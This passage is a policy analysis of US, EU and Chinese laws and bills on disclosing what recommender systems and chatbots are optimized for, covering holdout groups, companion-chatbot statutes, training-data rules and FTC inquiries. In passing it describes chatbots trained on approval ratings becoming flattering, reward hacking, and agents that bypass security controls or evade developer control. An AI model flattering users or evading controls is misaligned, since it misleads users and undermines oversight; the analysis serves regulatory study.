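### Comparisons lasting at least 12 months

A platform would have to exempt at least one group of users, called a holdout group, from changes to the design of its recommender systems for at least 12 months. Every year, it would have to publish its measures of "long-term user value" for the holdout group and for the rest of its users.

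The bill defines long-term user value as outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences, expressed through surveys, settings or other explicit statements and not inferred from engagement data. A short test may show that a change makes people watch more this week, but not whether they will be glad of it a year later.

Suppose a video site asks users whether their time on it was well spent. After a year, 64% of the holdout group say yes, compared with 58% of everyone else (both figures invented). The public would learn that the year's changes together had made the site worse by users' own account, but not which change was responsible. The site wouldn't have to publish viewing time or revenue, so the public couldn't tell whether it had gained from the decline.

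The platform would also choose its own measures, and could pick ones that are easy to do well on. An auditor would check the comparison and the published results each year, but the bill doesn't expressly require the auditor to judge whether the measures are good.

The November bill would also require platforms that use personal data to configure their recommender systems, by default, to maximize one or more measures of long-term user value. The earlier toolkit required platforms only to offer such a feed as an option, except to minors, who would get it by default. The bill would set an objective as well as requiring companies to disclose their own, and a poor holdout result could be evidence that a platform hadn't complied.

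The attorney general could exempt changes that prevent direct and immediate harm without increasing engagement or revenue. A site that stopped recommending self-harm videos, for example, might not have to keep showing them to the holdout group.

### The versions in Alabama, Illinois and Minnesota

Representative Ben Robbins, a Republican, introduced the Alabama Legislature's *HB171* (2026) in January. Senator Sue Rezin, also a Republican, introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), SB 3454, in February. In March, Minnesota Democrats introduced HF 3980 in the House and a companion bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), in the Senate.

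| Part of the model bill | Alabama HB 171 | Illinois SB 3454 | Minnesota SF 4380 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers more than social media | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inputs and grouped weights | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Yearly team targets | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Default feed for long-term value | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| 12-month comparisons and audits | Dropped | Kept | Kept |
| Fixed damages for users | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |

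In addition to the disclosures, Alabama's bill would have required age checks or parental consent for "addictive feeds", roughly feeds that rank users' posts based on personal information. It would also have banned notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. The attorney general could have sought up to $5,000 per violation, but only after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem, so a platform could have withheld the disclosures without penalty until it received notice.

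The institute called HB 171's disclosures the strongest measure it knew of in the country for making algorithmic parameters understandable. That seems too generous on weights, because Vermont had already passed a law requiring companies to explain how much each input counts relative to the others, which is more than HB 171's four groups would show. The main advance in Alabama's bill was the disclosure of product-team targets.

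None of the bills got out of committee. HB 171 died in the House Children and Senior Advocacy committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). In Illinois, the Senate extended SB 3454's deadline to 15 May, and the bill gained a second Republican sponsor. On 22 May it went back to the committee that decides where bills go next, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Assignments*. It had received no recorded vote, though it remains formally alive until the legislature's term ends in January 2027.

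The Knight-Georgetown Institute gave the Minnesota bills its warmest support, describing them in *Minnesota Lawmakers Introduce State Legislation Modeled on KGI’s Better Algorithmic Feeds Guidelines* as the year's most significant effort of this kind. The legislative session ended in May. LegiScan lists no action on HF 3980 after its referral to a House commerce committee on 5 March, and LegiPlex's *Minnesota 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) lists none on SF 4380 after its introduction on 11 March.

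That year, Illinois and Minnesota instead passed laws on children's feeds. Illinois's law, HB 5511, whose sponsors included Rezin, became a public act on 31 July. It requires platforms to get a user's age from the device's operating system and adjust features such as algorithmic feeds for minors, according to NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026). Such laws restrict what children see but don't require platforms to disclose what their feeds are optimized to increase.

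### Objections and the drafters' answers

The state bills stalled early, so the industry's likely case against them has to be inferred mainly from its objections to similar laws. Project DISCO, a blog run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, opposed earlier Minnesota bills that would have limited daily engagement and imposed a system for ranking content. It argued that the bills wrongly treated any algorithm that sorts posts by users' preferences as manipulative and would leave Minnesotans with a worse service than other Americans.

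The institute responds that lawmakers don't have to choose between feeds that maximize engagement and chronological ones. Its bill would keep personalized ranking but change what the default feed maximizes. This answers the objection that the law would ban algorithms, but not the objection that the state would be deciding what a product is for. A company that believes viewing time is the best evidence of what people want would still have to optimize its default feed for something else. The disclosure clauses avoid this problem because a company could comply without changing its feed.

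NetChoice's trade-secret objection to Minnesota's existing law would also apply to the model bill, which contains no exemption for trade secrets. The bill limits what competitors learn by requiring only grouped weights and "high-level" objectives. That may not be enough for team targets, because a rival could learn the company's strategy from a plan to raise viewing among 18- to 24-year-olds by 10%. Rules could reduce the damage by letting companies publish targets after the year they cover has ended.

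The drafters seem to underestimate the objection about cost. Because the bill has no minimum size, a small online shop with personalized suggestions would need a year-long holdout group and an annual audit. If the shop had only a few hundred customers in the state, comparing the holdout group with other customers would probably be too imprecise to mean anything. Users could also sue for at least $5,000 each per violation, so one missing disclosure could cost a platform with 100,000 users in the state $500 million. Illinois dropped the fixed damages, which looks sensible.

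On free speech, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Introducing Model Legislation for Better Algorithmic Feeds* acknowledges that courts might not uphold laws based on the model. The toolkit treats optimization as separate from content moderation, because a platform designs it before, and independently of, the particular posts it delivers. Whether courts will accept that distinction depends on how they answer the First Amendment questions already before them in the Minnesota case. The institute also advises legislators to justify the disclosure of team targets in a bill's findings, which a state's lawyers could then cite.

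### The federal bill, H.R. 6253

The *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill, contains the clearest duty to disclose an objective in any of these American laws and bills. It would require a platform's terms to identify "any quantity" that its personalized recommendation system is designed to optimize, such as time spent or a specific measure of engagement, and to describe broadly how important each one is. The platform would have to update this notice whenever it made a material change.

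This requirement is close to the item on objectives that the European Parliament tried and failed to add to the Digital Services Act. A video site that ranked mainly by predicted viewing time would have to say so, and saying that it ranks videos "to help you find videos you'll enjoy" would not be enough.

But the bill has large gaps. It requires the notice only for minors with accounts, though adults could presumably read the same terms. The notice has to cover only personalized systems, yet the bill also requires platforms to give minors a default feed that doesn't use their behaviour. A site could still rank that feed for engagement, as it could under Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, and wouldn't have to disclose this. Most minors might therefore use a feed whose objective is undisclosed.

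The trade-secret clause could undo even this limited duty. It exempts information "relating to a trade secret" and confidential business information, and a company could claim that its objective is both. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which would enforce the bill, could reply that naming viewing time as an objective reveals no secret formula, and that Congress can't have meant to cancel its own requirement. A company would have a stronger claim to withhold numerical weights, but the bill doesn't require platforms to disclose them.

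H.R. 6253 would also prevent states from enforcing laws that cover its requirements. Minnesota's and Vermont's rules on explaining ranking systems would be at risk, at least for minors. Rules on experiments or team targets should be safer because the federal bill has no equivalent. If Congress passed it unchanged, Vermont families' right to know relative weights could be replaced by a right to a general description, which companies might try to withhold.

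A House subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee by voice vote on 11 December 2025, according to Open States' *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025). PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Transparency and Choice Act* (2025) still showed it in committee in July 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

The House passed a larger package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, from Rep. Guthrie's office, describes an opt-out from personalized recommendations for minors but no duty to disclose what a feed is designed to increase. The package would let states give minors greater protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But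 Senate Showdown Looms* reports that Senate sponsors of a related bill have declared the package "dead" in their chamber.

### How the model bill would apply to a chatbot

H.R. 6253 excludes standalone chatbots because it covers only services that primarily provide a forum for users' content. The model bill's definition of an online platform includes any website or app, so ChatGPT could be covered if it used personal data to recommend, say, products or custom versions of the chatbot. OpenAI would then have to explain those recommendations, but not necessarily the answers the chatbot composes.

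The difficulty is the word "item", which the bill defines as "any media eligible for display by a recommender system", with text among its examples. A chatbot's answer is text, but the bill, like Vermont's law, is hard to apply to newly composed answers. The definition would fit better if a chatbot drafted several answers and a reward model picked the one to show. Most reward models are used in training, where this argument doesn't apply.

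If an answer did count as an item, a thumbs-up would be engagement, because the definition includes "indications of approval or disapproval" such as likes and dislikes. The company couldn't use thumbs ratings to measure long-term user value. A user's written request to "tell me when I'm wrong" would count as better evidence, because the bill lists prompts among the information users expressly provide.

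The bill is less clear about how to classify replies to questions such as "Which answer do you prefer?" It treats replies to a platform's questions as survey data, not engagement, so a company could try to classify side-by-side preferences as high-value data. But a quick choice between two answers may reward flattery just as a thumbs-up does. The best argument against that classification would be the requirement that preferences be "deliberative" and "forward-looking."

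Legislators who wanted to cover chatbots would have to change several terms.

| Term in the model bill | Why it fits a chatbot badly | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Suggests media that exists before selection | Include answers that a system generates |
| Recommender system | Selects, orders or ranks items | Include systems that compose answers |
| Weights | Settings that control a recommender's output | Include the weights of reward signals used in training |
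| Design changes, for holdout groups | Changes to a recommender system | Include retraining and new model versions |
| Product teams | Teams that design recommender systems | Include teams that train chatbots or choose versions to release |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (KIDS Act, 2026) has wording that other bills could borrow. It defines a chatbot partly as a system that "generates or selects content in response to user inputs", and separately defines personalized recommendation systems as systems that suggest, promote or rank content. A court could take the separate definitions as a sign that legislators don't expect a definition of ranking to cover conversation.

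Changing the definition of weights would make it cover the training reward, though it is unclear how useful those numbers would be. The holdout rule would need more than a new definition, because a group that kept last year's chatbot would miss a year of improvements in accuracy, which could easily hide any harm from a reward for flattery. Comparing two current models that differ only in the reward signal under study would be more informative, but training and running a second model would cost far more than leaving some users on an old set of feed weights.

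The team-targets clause needs the least change to cover chatbots. It concerns how a company judges its employees, so it doesn't depend on whether an answer counts as an item or when the company computes a reward. With a few added words about chatbot teams, the clause would require a company to disclose, for example, that it judged its post-training team by users' approval and its growth team by how many people returned each week. The amendment would have to cover the people who choose which version to release. Otherwise a company could publish its researchers' accuracy targets and leave out the retention target it used to choose that version.

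For the April 2025 update, such a disclosure could have shown whether OpenAI was judging its ChatGPT teams by user approval, which OpenAI doesn't say in its own accounts. It would have shown that OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the reward only if a team's target mentioned them.

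## US laws on companion chatbots and frontier AI developers

Several American laws name chatbots or AI models directly, so they apply whether or not a generated answer counts as an "item" in a ranked list. None of them requires a company to disclose what it trains a model to maximize. Oregon and Washington restrict some designs that keep minors talking to chatbots, and a company accused of breaking those rules might have to reveal its objectives in court. A California law on training data comes closest to requiring public disclosure, because developers probably have to mention users' ratings if they train on them.

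### SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 on 13 October 2025. The statute regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship across several conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). A system can fit this definition even if the company doesn't market it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

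An early version of SB 243 would have required operators, the companies that offer these chatbots, to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals" or encouraging more engagement. Rewards here are things the user receives, such as praise or a new picture of the chatbot's character, not the reward signal used to train a model. Slot machines also pay out unpredictably, and people keep playing partly because the next win could come at any moment. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, operators would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and publish a summary of the findings.

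The enacted law contains neither duty. A bill digest on CalMatters appears to show legislators replacing the clause on rewards with a duty to tell users that they aren't talking to a person. Legislators had some reason to narrow the clause, because "encouraging increased engagement" could describe a language tutor that suggests another lesson. But they also dropped the more precise part about unpredictable rewards.

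SB 243 as enacted requires operators to publish their protocol for handling users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The statute mentions objectives only in its definition of AI, which describes a system that works towards "explicit or implicit objectives".

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. *AB 1064* (California Legislature, 2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. The listed behaviour also included optimizing engagement in a way that overrode the bill's other safeguards. A company defending itself against a claim about engagement would have had to explain what it had optimized. But it would also have had to show that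 its chatbot wasn't capable of any of the listed behaviour, which is very hard to do for a language model. Newsom objected that the bill could amount to a ban on minors' using these products.

### Oregon and Washington

Washington's HB 2225 became law on 24 March 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Washington House Bill 2225* (2026). Oregon's governor signed SB 1546 a week later, according to Digital Policy Alert. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and revive the idea that California had dropped.

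Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" meant to reinforce behaviour or maximize the time they spend with it. The companion also must not send unsolicited messages of simulated loneliness or distress in response to a minor who wants to leave. These duties apply when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

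The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) covers "manipulative engagement techniques" that lead a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. Examples include prompting the user to return for companionship, discouraging breaks, and offering excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

Operators must publish their crisis protocols and the number of times they referred users to crisis services, but neither state requires them to publish anything about training objectives. A parent could therefore learn how many referrals a company made in a year, but not whether it had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations.

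The laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) describes Oregon's definition as narrower because it depends on how a system behaves and not only on what it can do. Oregon's law covers a chatbot only if it simulates a relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and sustaining a personal dialogue. A general-purpose chatbot that only responds to users' messages might not qualify. Washington's definition covers systems that give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across interactions, a description that fits ChatGPT fairly well.

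The one clause about training in Oregon's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from materially misrepresenting its identity, capabilities or training data to a minor, including when the minor asks directly. If a 14-year-old asks whether the chatbot learns from her thumbs-up ratings, and the company does train on them, a "no" would probably be a misrepresentation. The clause may not cover a false answer about whether the company trained the chatbot to keep her talking, because an objective isn't clearly part of a chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data. The chatbot could also decline to answer, and it may not be able to answer accurately, because a model has no reliable knowledge of how its developer scored it.

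### California's Adam's Law

Newsom signed a second chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Most of the law's duties begin on 1 July 2027 and apply only to operators that allow children to use their companion chatbots.

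*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day. These limits reduce the benefit of training a chatbot to prolong conversations, though a company could still train one to make children use their full two hours and come back the next day.

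Operators must produce three kinds of document.

| Document | Who sees it | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The operator and presumably its auditor | Results of evaluations for harm to children, and how the operator tested |
| Child safety policy | The public | A high-level description of how the chatbot's design prevents harm |
| Independent audit report | The operator, and the attorney general on request "for cause" | Whether the operator complied with the act |

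None of the documents that SB 1119 requires has to state what the chatbot is optimized for. The risk assessment must concern the chatbot's "design, configuration, and operation", which could include its reward signals, but the required contents are evaluation results and methods. An operator must also document the measures it takes to reduce a risk, so if it gave users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings less weight in training to make the chatbot less flattering, that document should mention the change. The public probably wouldn't see it, because the child safety policy needs only a high-level description, and an audit report that reaches the attorney general stays confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

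Operators in California must do the assessment before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and a substantial modification includes any update that materially changes "functionality or performance". This timing is better than under the EU's Digital Services Act, which might not require a new assessment for a retrained model with the same features. A company that started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its training reward would find it harder to argue that this wasn't a substantial modification, though it could still say that it expected little effect.

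An operator may also not know what its chatbot's model was optimized for. Many companion apps run on models that other companies trained, and the law places its duties on whoever makes the chatbot available to users. The operator can test how much the model flatters children but would have to ask the developer what the training rewarded.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) traces AI flattery to post-training on human feedback. The committee also quotes researchers who found that people trusted flattering AI more and wanted to use it again, so that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". The bill then before the committee defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement", but the enacted law has no such definition.

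### How a ban could reveal an objective

A law that only requires disclosure would let a company reward its chatbot for longer conversations as long as it said so. A ban on that design would force the company to stop, but users might never learn what it had done. Enforcing the ban could reveal the objective, depending on what the accuser has to prove.

| Text | What it restricts | Does the company's purpose matter? |
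|---|---|---|
| Oregon SB 1546 | Affirmations with the purpose of reinforcing behaviour or maximizing time | Yes |
| Washington HB 2225 | Excessive praise designed to create attachment or prolong use | Yes |
| California SB 1119, July 2026 version | Extreme validation with the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement | Yes, unless the effect is enough |
| California SB 1119 as enacted | Flattery disproportionate to the context | Not directly |

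Oregon's law lets injured people sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Suppose a family sues the operator of a companion app whose chatbot praises their 15-year-old son more warmly the longer he stays. The operator replies that users like compliments. The family can then look for evidence of the operator's purpose through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. They might find any of the following (all invented).

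| Evidence | How much it helps the family |
|---|---|
| Predicted session length makes up 30% of the training reward | A great deal, since the operator trained the chatbot to prolong conversations |
| The reward ignores session length, but a manager chose this version because sessions rose from 22 to 31 minutes | Quite a lot, since the operator selected the chatbot for time spent |
| The growth team's bonuses depend on daily minutes per user | Somewhat, but the family must still connect the target to the praise |
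| The reward includes thumbs-up ratings, and nobody tracked session length | Not much, since rewarding approval isn't the same as maximizing time |

A lawsuit can therefore reach the training reward, the choice of versions and the team's targets together, which no disclosure statute does. The family suing doesn't have to know in advance which of these introduced the objective.

The last row of the table shows a weakness of purpose tests. OpenAI didn't intend GPT-4o to flatter people, so a similar accident might not break Oregon's rule even if it kept teenagers talking for hours. California's test would cover such an accident, because flattery can be disproportionate whatever the company intended. But a prosecutor who can prove a violation from the chat logs has less need to ask what the model was rewarded for. Purpose tests also give companies a reason not to write down their objectives,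 although training a model without recording them in a configuration file is hard.

All three states require only "reasonable measures", which could make the training reward relevant even in California. If a company's reward encouraged excessive praise and the company installed a filter to remove it, a court could well decide that the filter alone was not reasonable. The company would probably have to disclose the reward to argue otherwise.

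Information disclosed through lawsuits will come out late and may stay private. Someone has to suffer harm and sue, the judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, and most civil cases settle before trial. Washington State offers a somewhat quicker route because a violation of its law also breaches the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets the attorney general demand documents before suing.

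### Safety frameworks under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York also regulate developers of frontier models, the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The count includes operations used for reinforcement learning, but the law doesn't require developers to disclose what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

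A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and the results of its risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Such risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

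Such a framework could cover rewards. If a developer found that rewarding agents for finishing tasks led them to bypass security controls, it might describe a change to the reward as a safety measure, or it could describe only its tests and monitoring. The law leaves out flattery and compulsive use almost entirely, because a chatbot that harms many people separately over several months does not cause a single incident. A developer can also remove trade secrets from what it publishes.

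New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Hochul and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, so it also concerns safety frameworks and not training objectives. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 gives them 15 days in most cases.

### Whether user ratings are training data

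California's AB 2013 is more promising, although its sponsors were mainly concerned with where developers get their data. Since 1 January 2026, developers of free or paid generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post documentation about "the data used by the developer to train" them (statute quoted in Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026, in *Trade Secrets 2026*).

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in post-training should count as training data. The act defines training to include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and each rating is a record attached to a particular answer. The ratings should count even if they trained only a separate reward model, which then scored the chatbot's answers to train it. The act requires a summary of the datasets used "in the development" of the system, and a company could hardly claim that the reward model played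 no part in developing the chatbot.

The summary must describe where the datasets came from, how they further the system's intended purpose, roughly how many data points they contain and when the developer collected them. For labelled data it must give the types of labels, and a thumbs-up is a label. A developer that took the act seriously might therefore post something like this (the figures are invented):

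> Since 2024, we have collected between 100 million and 1 billion thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users on the system's answers. We are still collecting them, and we use them to make answers more helpful.

That is more informative than the EU's public summary, which gives only a yes-or-no answer about user data. The types of labels would show Californians that the data included approval. The last sentence might even suggest an objective, though a company would choose the most flattering description of its purpose.

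The posting wouldn't show how much the ratings mattered, because it would list inputs without their weights. A developer could also write only "human feedback data" and argue that a high-level summary requires nothing more, although that wording seems to leave out the labels.

It is harder to say whether the act covers product metrics. Its definition of training includes "testing" and "validating", so records of how often users returned during an A/B test are arguably training data too. But in machine learning, those words usually mean checking a model against a fixed set of examples, and a court would probably read them that way. A developer that used retention to decide which versions to release could then leave the retention data out of its disclosure.

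AB 2013 requires developers to update the documentation before they release a substantial modification, which includes a material change produced by retraining or fine-tuning. If a company started training on ratings for the first time, users could learn of it from a new posting on the day of release. The main weakness is enforcement, because the law sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would presumably have to rely on California's general unfair competition law.

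### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect. The complaint calls it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP reports that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. The Fifth prohibits the government from taking private property without compensation, and xAI argues that its secrets about datasets are property.

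In early March 2026, a federal district court refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training-transparency law. The judge accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land. But xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish contained trade secrets, and the judge found its argument too abstract. The judge criticized xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

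That ruling addressed xAI's evidence at an early stage of the case and doesn't establish that every disclosure requirement about training is lawful. A company could make a more specific claim about reward weights than xAI made about datasets, for example by showing that it spent months finding a particular mix of signals.

xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the court that struck down California's content-moderation reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. The free speech question is again whether the state is compelling facts or opinions, and a list of datasets looks much more like a set of facts than a company's definition of hate speech does. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed on 22 July in support of transparency. It argues that AI companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work and that such laws can break this monopoly.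 The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal, and a decision would bind the federal trial courts in California, Oregon and Washington.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, can ask companies about their systems' objectives without a new law. On 11 September 2025, it ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists federal investigations of chatbots as one of the pressures behind the state laws.

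The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they generate answers, how they develop and approve characters, and how they measure harm before and after release. The question about money comes closest to asking about product metrics. An honest answer should explain whether advertising income affects which versions a company releases. The published list of topics doesn't mention reward signals, but it would be hard for a company to explain fully how it generates answers without discussing those signals.

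The answers go to the FTC, which must protect trade secrets and usually publishes a general report after such a study. Its study of social media and video services began with orders in December 2020 and led to a staff report in September 2024. If a study of chatbots took as long, the models it described would probably be out of use by the time the report appeared.

The FTC issued subpoenas in 2026 as part of an investigation of possible violations. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection inquiry that began over the summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Neither report mentions training objectives.

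The FTC could still pursue a company for misstating its objectives, because federal law prohibits deceptive statements to consumers. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. If a company said it didn't measure success by time spent while rewarding its model for longer sessions, the FTC could sue. This gives voluntary statements some legal force, but it also gives cautious companies a reason not to make them.

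### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could preempt many of these state laws, meaning override them with federal law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for another way to pass similar language that November. In December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so the statutes stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress preempts them.

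The most detailed proposal of 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft, released on 4 June, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

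A freeze on laws about development would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and AB 2013 most directly, since they regulate how companies build models or what they say about building them. The chatbot laws should be safer because they regulate a product that companies offer to minors. However, a company could argue that a rule against excessive praise affects development, because complying would require retraining the model. If the freeze blocked AB 2013, Californians would lose their best chance of learning that a chatbot had been trained on their ratings. The federal audits might examine rewards, but they would take place only twice a year and would not replace a public notice on the day a company releases a model.

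By mid-September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Congress does not appear to have passed a general override of state AI laws since then. The states have kept legislating, and California finished another round of AI and privacy laws at Governor Newsom's 30 September signing deadline (WilmerHale, 2026, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*). Any federal bill still pending will lapse when this Congress ends, two days after the Oregon and Washington laws take effect.

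## What a disclosure of chatbot reward signals would have to contain

No European or American law clearly requires chatbot makers to tell the public what they reward their models for. A legislature deciding what such a disclosure should contain could borrow from a 2022 academic template and from China's rules on algorithms, which already apply to chatbots.

### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* that designers document what a system is optimizing for and revise the document whenever the system changes. Model cards, the short standard descriptions that many developers publish, cover a model at one moment. A chatbot keeps changing as its developer retrains it on users' reactions, and a series of model cards can leave out the reasons for those changes.

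The template has six parts. For a chatbot, these are the most useful things it asks designers to record:

- the metrics included in the reward signal, and why the designers chose them
- metrics they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward
- whether they scale several terms to make one total, and how they decided on the scaling
- how they collect, filter and reuse data for retraining
- known cases of "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted
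- a log of updates, with the date of each and the reason for it.

The second item covers many product metrics.

Gilbert and colleagues tried the template on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and that let users flag bad answers. Legislators could copy some of the resulting questions almost unchanged. One is which metrics, such as conversation length or the ratio of negative to positive feedback, Meta used to evaluate the chatbot. Another is what outputs would make Meta take it offline. But BlenderBot 3 was an easy case, because its designers helped with the report and had already shared the language model with researchers.

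*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a related policy paper, recommends reward reports to regulators as well as designers, but a regulator would find many of the answers hard to check. "What is there to gain with the chosen approach?" is a good question for an engineering team to discuss, but a company could answer it with promotional claims, so a statute would need narrower questions.

### What companies disclose voluntarily

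*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang, Bommasani and co-authors, 2025) is the third edition of a project that scores AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. The 13 companies averaged 41, down 17 points from the previous year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy, so the fall doesn't prove that companies disclosed less. But only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier.

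IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. It sells mainly to other businesses, and the index found such companies considerably more open than those with consumer products. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though anyone can download their models.

A company's total out of 100 on the index indicates its general habits, but not whether it disclosed its rewards. Stanford (2025) attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. If that is right, voluntary reward reports would come mostly from the companies whose rewards need the least explanation.

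### China's rules on purposes and filing

Since March 2022, China has required companies to publicize the "basic principles, purposes and motives" of their algorithms and how those algorithms mainly operate, under Article 16 of the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (DigiChina translation, 2022). "Purposes and motives" is closer to an optimization objective than anything in Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The Chinese rules also expressly cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms, so they apply regardless of whether a chatbot's answer counts as an item in a ranked list.

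Companies whose services could sway public opinion or mobilize people must also tell the regulator, within 10 working days of launch, what type of algorithm they use. They must include their own assessment of the algorithm and the text they plan to publish, and report any changes within 10 working days. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

Some of the resulting disclosures about feeds are fairly specific. On 30 March 2025, the president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, announced a website explaining its recommendations (TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025)). The national regulator had begun a campaign against the misuse of algorithms some months earlier, the journalist Feng reported. Douyin's formula multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a "value weight", as X's does, according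 to Pandaily's *China's Next Wave*. In August 2025, Beijing's regulator ordered the platforms it supervises to publish the rationale, objectives and mechanisms of their algorithms, and displayed the results on its own WeChat account (MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025)). Collecting the statements in one place makes them much easier to compare than terms and conditions on dozens of separate websites.

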